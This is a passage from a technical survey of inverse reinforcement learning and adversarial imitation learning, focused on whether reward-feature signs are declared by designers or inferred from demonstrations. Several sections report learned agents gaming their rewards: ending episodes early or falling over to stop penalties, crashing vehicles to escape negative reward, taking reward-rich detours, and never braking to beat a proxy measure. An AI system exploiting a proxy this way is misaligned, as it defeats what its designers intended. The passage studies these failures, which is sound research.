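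Memarrast and colleagues state that their method needs the signs in advance. Declaring them is fairly safe here because every feature measures an error or a gap. Someone who thinks one of the gaps doesn't matter can give it a weight of zero, which the guarantee allows. The method is designed to beat the existing decisions on all four measures at once, which avoids the hard question of how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

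It beat between 96% and 100% of the reference decisions on all four, depending on the dataset and the amount of added noise. Existing algorithms, not people, produced the reference decisions, in some tests after the researchers had randomly changed 20% of the labels and group memberships. In the easiest case, the reoffending data without added noise, two older methods also beat all the reference decisions.

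Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes well-intentioned decisions. If the people making the decisions were prejudiced, an algorithm could beat them on every measure and still be unfair. Declaring the signs fixes which direction counts as improvement, but the demonstrations still determine how much improvement is enough.

### Focused satisficing

People often settle for a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. (This is a different Shah from the one whose learner tried to infer people's biases.) The paper assumes that each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, by standards that the learner never sees and that may change with experience or fatigue. If the learner's trajectory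 dominates the demonstration, the trajectory should be acceptable to that person too.

The method trains a policy directly on the subdominance loss, without learning a reward first. It can also compare short stretches of behaviour, so a good landing still counts after a clumsy approach.

They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making three simulated robots hop, run and walk. For each task, a partly trained program supplied 100 demonstrations of mixed quality. Amateur players also landed the spacecraft with a game controller. The table gives the average true reward for the demonstrations kept for testing, the main version of the method, a version that learned its own features, and T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations. T-REX used the same hand-made features as the main version.

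| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | Main version | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 116 | 199 | 198 | 200 |
| Spacecraft | 113 | 195 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,535 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 90 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Spacecraft, human players | 173 | −310 | 193 | −487 |

The main version beat the average demonstration on all six tests. On the five tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, it also dominated other demonstrations 1.03 to 2.64 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. The result for human players is the most relevant to learning from real experts, but it is fragile because the margin was small and the other four versions of the method all did worse than the players.

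The main version's features were costs that the designers knew to be worth reducing, such as the squared distance from the landing pad, but declaring the right sign for each feature was not enough. Since every step adds to the costs, a policy can lower all of them by ending the episode early. Shah and colleagues give an example in which each step adds a cost of 10 until the agent reaches its goal. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps has a total cost of 40, a slower success has 60, and a failure after three steps has only 30, so minimizing cost leads the learner to fail. This is the problem with constant shifts and episode length described earlier. They solve it by adding a fixed cost for each missing step when an episode ends early.

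### Where learned features get their signs

In the version with learned features, a neural network turns each state into three numbers, which Shah and colleagues require to be zero or more and treat as costs. Higher numbers come to mean worse behaviour because each demonstration is labelled acceptable or not acceptable, and the network learns to produce numbers on which the unacceptable demonstrations don't dominate the acceptable ones. Without these labels, the network could just as well produce large numbers for good landings.

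The signs are therefore inferred from someone's judgement of the demonstrations, not from the demonstrations alone. This worked better than the hand-made features on the walking robot. On the spacecraft with computer-generated demonstrations, the policy dominated other demonstrations 2.24 times as often as a random demonstration did, the best result for that task, but its true reward was −269. A spacecraft that crashes quickly could produce both results, because it has little time to accumulate costs. Whatever the cause, the hand-made features missed something that the true reward penalised, so a policy could dominate a demonstration on those features and still land badly.

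### Learning from failures

Labels like these can replace declared signs altogether. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, add a set of failed demonstrations to maximum causal entropy IRL. Each feature's weight is the sum of two parts. The algorithm adjusts the first part to match the successful demonstrations, as usual. The part that comes from the failures is

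w_k^F = (μ_k − μ_k^F)/λ,

where μ_k is the learner's total for feature k, μ_k^F is the average total in the failed demonstrations, and λ controls how much the failures count. If the failures have 4 collisions on average, the learner has 1 and λ is 10, this part is −0.3. The learner has fewer collisions than the failures, so the algorithm pushes it further in that direction.

The label "failed" doesn't identify what went wrong. A failed drive may have been good in every respect except the crash at the end. If the failures and successes have similar totals for a feature, the learner's total approaches both as it learns to match the successes, and the failures then add little to that feature's weight.

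Shiarlis and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one example, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, so being close to it had neither a positive nor a negative sign. When failed demonstrations were added, the learned reward near the obstacle was low. Like the advice in Kunapuli and colleagues' method, the failures supply evidence about dangers that good demonstrators avoid. Shiarlis and colleagues' method kept its advantage even when the successful demonstrations started from 2,000 different positions and the failures from only five.

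They also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real robot around people, and 59 failures in which someone deliberately made a simulated robot drive into people, follow them or stand too close. The method again did better than ordinary IRL. But the true reward was unknown, so the researchers measured success against rewards they had first learned from the same recordings.

Whoever staged those failures had already decided that running into people is bad. Staging failures is therefore close to declaring the signs, except that the designer does it by giving examples instead of constraining the weights. Accidental failures depend less on the designer's judgment, but someone still has to recognise them as failures.

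### Scores and rankings

Someone who performs a task badly, such as driving, may still be able to judge how well others do it. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) ask the expert to score demonstrations instead of giving them. They build on a method that El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin introduced in 2013. If the score is the total reward of a trajectory, it equals the sum of the trajectory's feature totals, each multiplied by its weight, and ordinary linear regression can recover the weights.

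In the earlier driving example, the careful policy has speed and collision totals of (6, 0) and a true value of 6. The hurried policy has totals of (10, 1) and a value of 0. A judge who gives them those scores supplies two equations:

6w₁ = 6 and 10w₁ + w₂ = 0.

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −10, so two scores determine the signs and sizes of both weights. With k features, the learner needs at least k trajectories whose feature totals are linearly independent. It doesn't matter who drove or how well, but the method now assumes that the judge is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to judges too, since a perverse judge would reverse every sign.

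Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with rewards from 10 for road to −10 for trees. The demonstrations were random walks, which ordinary IRL would learn nothing from. After nine scored walks, the learner's policy was almost 0.8 times as good as the best one, even when noise changed the scores by up to 100%. But the noise multiplied each score by a number between 0 and 2, so it could never turn a good score into a bad one, which made the signs easier to learn than the 100% figure suggests. The scores also came from a program that knew the true reward.

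In another test, the learner had about 63,000 features and only 30 scored walks. When the scores had no noise, its policy was more than 0.88 times as good as the best one. Thirty scores cannot determine 63,000 signs, so the algorithm favoured solutions that set most of the weights to zero. This produced a good policy but gives little evidence about the sign of any one feature.

Many people find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to give each a score. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns from such rankings. It looks for a reward that gives higher totals to the better demonstrations and then optimises it, so the result can be better than the best of them. A ranking contains less information than a score. If a judge prefers careful driving to hurried driving, and hurried driving to aimless driving with totals of (5, 6), then

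−4w₁ − w₂ > 0 and 5w₁ − 5w₂ > 0.

Together these require a negative weight on collisions, but the weight on speed can have either sign. The judge has to compare more drives to determine which.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues published a later method that produces the rankings automatically. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the method assumes that a policy copied from the demonstrations is better than a more random one. It needs no judge, but it again assumes that the demonstrators do better than chance, which fails if most of them are very bad.

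Shah and colleagues compared T-REX with their own method after removing the best 10% to 40% of the demonstrations. Their method mostly held up better, except on the running robot, where T-REX did exceptionally well, and on the pole, where both still beat the best demonstrations. This is some evidence that declared signs are more useful than rankings when the data are poor. But Shah and colleagues had chosen features suited to each task, and they didn't test what happens if a sign is wrong.

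### Watching somebody learn

If a beginner crashes three times per trip and an undirected driver crashes twice, the beginner seems to like collisions. But if she crashed five times per trip last week, she is probably trying to avoid them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses this kind of evidence to infer an agent's reward from how its policy changes. A learner also gets into situations that an expert would avoid, so its behavior provides evidence about dangers.

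They describe the agent's policy by a list of parameters, θ, and assume that it changes them in whatever direction increases its reward fastest:

θ_new = θ_old + α·∇μ(θ_old)·w.

In this equation, ∇μ gives the effect of each parameter on each feature total, and α is now the size of the agent's step. Suppose the agent has a single parameter, caution, and raising it by one unit reduces collisions by 2. If the agent raises it by 0.1 with a step size of 0.05, then 0.1 = 0.05 × (−2) × w, so the collision weight w is −1. The sign of w depends only on whether the agent raises or lowers its caution, even if it still drives badly.

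An observer usually doesn't know the step size, so Ramponi and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and require it to be positive. With a step size of −0.05, the same change would give a weight of +1. This requirement plays the same role as assuming β > 0 for an expert, but the agent only has to be learning in the right direction and need not perform well yet. It is also weaker than the assumption in an earlier method by Jacq and colleagues that every change is an improvement, because a step in the right direction can overshoot and make the agent temporarily worse.

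The observer has to estimate the policies and ∇μ from recordings made at each stage. Ramponi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error, but part of that bound shrinks only with more recordings per stage, not with more stages. The assumption that the demonstrator is learning can also fail for people. If a tired driver crashes more often every hour, the method would treat the decline as learning and infer that he likes collisions.

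The method infers signs from changes in the agent's parameters, so it stops working once the agent settles on a policy. This matters little if the agent settled because it had become good at the task. But a driver who has made the same mistake for twenty years has also settled, and watching him for longer will not show whether crashing has a negative reward for him.

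## How far declared signs can be trusted, and what a false one costs

When a designer declares that collisions are bad, the learner doesn't have to infer that sign from the demonstrations, so a driver who has made the same mistake for twenty years can't mislead it about the sign. However, the demonstrations then can't correct the sign if the designer is wrong.

### The loss from a false sign

In an invented example with two features, the expert's totals are (0.6, 0.4) and the only other policy's are (0.7, 0.7). The designer declares both features good. The other policy beats the expert by 0.1 on the first feature and 0.3 on the second, so Syed and Schapire's game selects it and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.1 if the declared signs are correct.

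But suppose the true weights are (0.5, −0.5). The expert's value is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the learner's is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0. The learner has lost 0.10 by trying to improve on the expert, whereas feature matching would have lost nothing.

In general, let d_i be the learner's gain over the expert on feature i, counted in the declared direction, and let |w_i| be the size of the true weight. Then

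true gain = Σ |w_i|d_i (correct signs) − Σ |w_i|d_i (false signs).

Each false sign makes the result 2|w_i|d_i worse than the designer expects, because what the designer counts as a gain is a loss of the same size. In the example, a designer who knew the sizes of the weights would expect a gain of 0.2. The false sign lowers this by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, to −0.1.

The learner can still make a net gain if the feature with the false sign has little weight. With true weights of (0.8, −0.2), the same policy gains 0.08 on the first feature and loses 0.06 on the second, for a net gain of 0.02. But the feature with the false sign never adds to the gain, because the optimal policy in the game never has a negative d_i.

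Syed and Schapire's theorem remains true when a sign is false, because it includes an allowance of 2ε_R/(1 − γ) for rewards that the features can't express. Here ε_R is the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the closest permitted reward. Suppose that two features range from 0 to 1 and both equal 1 in some state. If the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), the true reward in that state is 0, while every permitted reward is 1, so ε_R is at least 1. With γ = 0.9, the theorem allows the learner's value to fall 20 or more below the expert's. No two policies can differ in value by more than 10, so the guarantee is worthless, and the algorithm's output doesn't show this.

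### Features that are good only up to a point

Syed and Schapire declared a positive sign for speed, which treats faster driving as better at every speed. On a real road, going faster is usually good up to some speed and dangerous beyond it. Following distance has the same problem, since a driver can be too close to the car in front or far enough behind to hold up traffic. Either sign the designer declares for such a feature is false on one side of the best value.

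A declared sign can also be right for every speed in the recordings and wrong at slightly higher speeds. That matters more for a learner that tries to outperform the expert than for one that copies him. If the expert drives at 90 km/h and the designer has declared speed good, a learner trying to outperform him looks for policies that drive faster than 90, where the recordings can't be used to check the sign.

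The designer can restore a constant sign by splitting the feature at a threshold T. One new feature is min(v, T), the part of the speed v up to the threshold, and the other is max(v − T, 0), the part above it. The table uses T = 100 km/h.

| Speed | Part up to 100 | Part above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 |

The two parts add up to the speed, and if 100 is the best speed, more of the first is always good and more of the second is always bad. The split also lets the learner distinguish a driver who holds a steady 100 from one who spends equal time at 80 and 120. Both average 100, but on the two new features the steady driver averages (100, 0) and the erratic driver averages (90, 10).

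The designer now has to know where to split the speed feature. If the best speed is 110 and he splits at 100, the negative sign on speed above 100 is false between 100 and 110. The right threshold also differs between a motorway and a town, so he may need a separate split for each kind of road. And a driver who never exceeds 100 provides no evidence about how bad speeding is compared with, say, changing lanes.

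Splitting a feature can also remove the guarantee that the learner will improve on the driver it learns from. A driver who never exceeds the threshold has a total of zero on the second feature, which is the best possible, so the game value v* is zero however slowly he drives. Before the split, a learner that drove faster might have been guaranteed to outperform him, but now it has that guarantee only if he exceeds the threshold.

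A single feature |v − T| with a negative sign would avoid the extra weight, but it penalizes driving 20 km/h too slowly as much as driving 20 km/h too fast. A designer who doesn't know T could instead declare only that extra speed does not become more valuable as speed rises, so the weight on the second part is no larger than the weight on the first. This is true of most such features, but it permits the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), under which more speed is always good or always bad. The worst-case learner must then match the expert's total speed, just as it would if the designer had left the sign of speed open.

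### Context and proxies

A feature's weight can also depend on the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that a feature's importance often changes while the underlying preference stays the same. A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one, and the person wants the robot to be safe in both cases. The weight on closeness to the stove can be zero when the stove is cold and strongly negative when it is hot, without becoming positive. If most features behave like this, context will rarely make a declared sign wrong.

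One method replaces each feature with a "calibrated" version, a learned function of the feature and the rest of the robot's state. To train it, a person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects the feature, or that there is no difference. With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many questions about preferences as the baseline methods. Twelve people also used it to teach a robot their own contextual preferences. However, a person answering the training question has already settled the feature's sign, since judging whether a robot "respects" its distance from a stove means having decided whether closer or farther is better.

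Some features change sign with context. Braking hard is bad on an empty road and good when a child runs in front of the car. The designer can split this feature in two, as he split speed at a threshold, and declare one sign for hard braking on a clear road and another for hard braking with an obstacle ahead. A calibrated feature could in principle learn the reversal, since its function may rise with the original feature in one context and fall in another. But the cases Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use to motivate calibrated features are ones where context changes how much a feature matters rather than its sign.

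Proxies are harder to repair. Suppose the designer can't measure how well a driver anticipates traffic, and counts uses of the brake instead. Among ordinary drivers, those who brake less may well be better, so he declares braking bad. A learner can then beat all of them on this measure by never braking. The video recommender described earlier had the same fault when it chose videos only to get them watched.

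The designer's evidence for the sign was a correlation among people who were trying to drive well, and the learner breaks that correlation by pursuing the proxy directly. Adding collisions to the list of features would help, but the designer has to notice what the proxy leaves out.

### Signs that come with the method

A designer may also impose a sign without meaning to, because the algorithm requires one. *Maximum Margin Planning*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, describes how to learn costs under which a planner's best route imitates the expert's. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a summary of that work by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, gives A* and Dijkstra's algorithm as examples of planners that can use the method. Dijkstra's algorithm is reliable only if no step has a negative cost. If a loop had a negative total cost, there would be no lowest-cost route, because every extra lap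 would reduce the total.

Anyone who learns costs for such a planner therefore has to keep the cost of every step at zero or above. A single feature can still have a negative cost. If open ground costs 5 and a paved surface reduces that by 2, paving has a cost of -2, but the total is still 3. The planner can't represent a driver who enjoys being on the road and would take a longer route for its own sake.

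Adding a constant to every step's cost doesn't solve the problem, because it can change which route the planner chooses. Suppose a direct route has two steps costing 1 each, and a scenic route has six steps that the driver enjoys, costing −1 each. The totals are 2 and −6, so the driver takes the scenic route. Adding 3 to every step makes all the costs positive, but the totals become 8 and 12, so the planner chooses the direct route.

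Multiplicative updates also impose signs, because each weight keeps the sign it started with. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5 and the best fit to the data is −0.5. An algorithm that subtracts 0.1 at each step reaches zero after five steps and −0.5 after ten. If the algorithm instead halves the weight at each step, the weight is about 0.0005 after ten steps and never reaches zero. A weight that keeps shrinking under multiplicative updates is a warning that the feature is irrelevant or has the opposite sign to the one assumed.

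Ziebart and colleagues' method for beating each demonstration separately may not produce even that warning. In its simplest form, the update multiplies a weight by exp(ηα), where the step size η and the slope α are never negative, so the weight never shrinks. If the designer wrongly calls a feature a cost, demonstrators who like it will have plenty of it, and the learner will easily have less. The update then raises the weight little, if at all, and the feature loses influence as the other weights grow. But the learner still avoids the feature wherever it can do so without doing worse on the others.

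### Inferring what is forbidden

Constraint inference looks for states that the experts were not allowed to enter. Every state it finds is forbidden by definition, so the only open question is which states belong on the list. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers such a list from experts with different preferences. The method groups the demonstrations, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share.

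The candidates for constraints are the states that no demonstration visits. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a path is exp(reward)/Z, but Z now sums over only the permitted paths. Forbidding an unvisited state removes paths from Z, which makes the demonstrations more probable or leaves their probability unchanged, so the data can never be evidence against such a constraint. At each step, the method adds the constraint that raises the likelihood most, and it stops when the increase falls below a threshold.

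A short calculation for a single group of experts shows how often this goes wrong. If a share p of the paths, weighted by their probability, crosses a certain square, forbidding that square multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1/(1 − p). With 20 demonstrations and p = 0.2, the log-likelihood rises by 20 × ln(1/0.8) ≈ 4.5. Experts who don't mind the square would miss it by chance in all 20 demonstrations with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. For any p, this probability equals e raised to the negative of the log-likelihood gain. A threshold of 3 on the gain therefore gives each harmless square up to a 5% chance of a false constraint, and a grid with 30 harmless squares could have one or two.

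Shah and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with ten demonstrations from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. They attribute these errors to the data's limited coverage. Using experts with different tastes helps, because a square that one expert avoids only out of dislike may lie on the other's route.

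### Rewards for staying alive and for ending early

The most thoroughly tested sign assumption is in adversarial imitation learning. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator estimates the probability, D, that a state and action came from the expert. The learner's reward rises with D, but researchers use several formulas for the reward.

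| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas encourage the learner to resemble the expert. But when an episode can end early, the software usually gives a reward of zero for the remaining time, so the problem with constant shifts and episode length described earlier returns. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the learner benefits from prolonging the episode, while log D is always negative, so the learner benefits from ending it. Choosing either formula therefore amounts to declaring a sign for the feature "the episode continues".

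*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The demonstrations never include the step back, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0 and a reward of zero. The learner and the expert both take the step from 1 to 2 in half their moves, so D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final step makes up a quarter of the learner's moves and half the expert's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path is worth about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The learner therefore gets more reward by taking the detour, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the step back as one the expert would never take.

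They then fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action to show how much a learner can achieve from the sign alone. The learner received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did, and no information from the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, it still reached about a third of the expert's score. That was better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Because every step earned a positive reward, the learner had a reason to stay upright, which is most of what a beginner has to learn on this task.

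The same sign was harmful when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in virtual reality to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and 600 demonstrations, the learner failed completely.

They infer the missing sign by adding an "absorbing" state that the agent enters when an episode ends, and letting the discriminator assign it a reward too. If the experts finish early and the learner doesn't, being finished looks like expert behaviour and earns a higher reward. With this change, the learner quickly learned the arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

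*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compares the formulas on five small grid tasks. In the first two, the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it also ends early if the agent fails by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order, or touching lava. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

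| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Choose a door | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

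With a positive reward, the agents wandered until time ran out. In the empty room, agents given a constant penalty solved the task without demonstrations, because only reaching the goal stopped the penalty. On the last three tasks, the learned reward for the absorbing state beat the positive reward but did worse than both the trained negative reward and the formula that allows both signs. Jena and colleagues suggest that it fell short because it treats all endings alike. Ending at the goal is good and ending in lava is bad, so no single sign for "the episode has ended" can be right in both cases. However, they used their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method and did only three training runs per task.

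Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, seems to find the opposite. The positive reward did well on all six simulated robots, while log D did well on only two. The formula that allows both signs failed on three of the robots, with normalised scores close to zero, and was unreliable on a fourth. Wang presents these results as conflicting with those of Kostrikov and colleagues.

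Wang's results come closer to confirming that the sign of a reward matters when an agent can end the episode. On the four robots where the negative reward failed, the episode ends if the robot falls over, so staying upright is a large part of the task. On the other two, episodes have a fixed length, and the three formulas gave nearly equal scores. The formula that can take either sign has the same problem as the negative one, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour and most rewards are negative. The learner may learn to fall over, which stops the penalties, before it learns to walk. The positive formula fails on tasks that reward an agent for ending the episode quickly, and Wang tested none of these.

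A positive sign isn't sufficient either. Wang tried e^D, which is always at least 1, but it failed on one robot and did poorly on three others. He suspects it gives too much reward to behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. On the five tasks with variable-length episodes, the positive reward did much better than the others without an absorbing state, but lost its advantage when they added one. They conclude that much of the apparent learning came from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

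Engineers still have to deal with this problem in driving simulation. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula that allows both signs, in a simulator where a vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator is usually right, so the average reward is negative, and a vehicle can stop accumulating it by crashing. Earlier work added a constant of 5 to every reward. The 2025 paper instead adjusts the constant after each round of training to keep the average reward at a positive target. For one existing model, this cut the collision rate among vehicles from 1.38% to 0.70% on one dataset and from 1.09% to 0.67% on another.

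The constant amounts to a declaration that staying on the road is good, which few people would dispute. But its size also had to be chosen, and the best target was 33 on one dataset and 9 on the other. Raising the target too far made the vehicles safer but less realistic, which is a problem in a simulator meant to show how people drive.

Positive rewards remain in use. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a reward between 0 and 1, partly on the grounds that bounded rewards can make training more stable, and *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same range. Neither reward can be negative, so whether a learner finishes a task promptly will again depend on how the software treats the end of an episode.

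### Comparing the two errors

A designer who could declare a sign or infer it needs to know how likely each is to be wrong and what the mistake would cost. Suppose that the learner can move a feature's total by d in either direction from the expert's. Acting on the right sign gains |w|d, acting on the wrong sign loses |w|d, and copying the expert gains nothing. If p is the probability that the sign is wrong, the expected gain is

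(1 − 2p)|w|d.

The formula is the same whether the sign is declared by the designer or inferred from the data, so declaring it is better than inferring it only if the declaration is less likely to be wrong. Both are better than copying if p is below one half.

The next table compares declared and inferred signs for the expert who repeatedly chooses between two options that differ in one feature, which he dislikes. The learner infers the sign from the majority of his choices and copies him if there is a tie. The last column shows how reliable the designer must be for a declared sign to do better than an inferred one.

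| How often the expert takes the option | Choices observed | Wrong sign inferred | Tie | Declaring is better if the designer's chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 4.7% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 30 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 45% | 10 | 26.2% | 23.4% | 37.9% |
| 45% | 30 | 23.1% | 12.4% | 29.3% |

A designer who is right about signs 95% of the time should declare the sign if he has ten choices to learn from, but not if he has thirty and the preference is strong. If the preference is weak, he should declare it with either ten or thirty choices, though the decision matters less.

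These figures favour inference because they assume that the expert is better than chance and that the analyst has the right list of options. More data would not correct either assumption if it were false. Nor would it correct a falsely declared sign, unless the designer had stated the sign as a soft prior. The designer's own error rate is harder to find. Syed and Schapire, and Ziebart and colleagues, gave their learners only signs that they believed to be right, so their experiments don't help to estimate it.

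The cost of an error also depends on how good the expert is, because the room for improvement is rarely equal to the room for harm. If the learner could gain g units on a feature by moving it the right way and lose h by moving it the wrong way, acting on a sign is better than copying only if

p < g/(g + h).

When a good driver averages 0.1 collisions per trip, a learner can remove at most 0.1. If a learner with the wrong sign could cause 8 more, acting on the declared sign is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below about 1.2%. For a bad driver who averages 8 collisions, where the learner could remove all 8 with the right sign or add 2 with the wrong one, the limit is 80%. The bad driver's recordings are also the most likely to produce a false inferred sign, so declaring the sign is most useful when the expert is bad.
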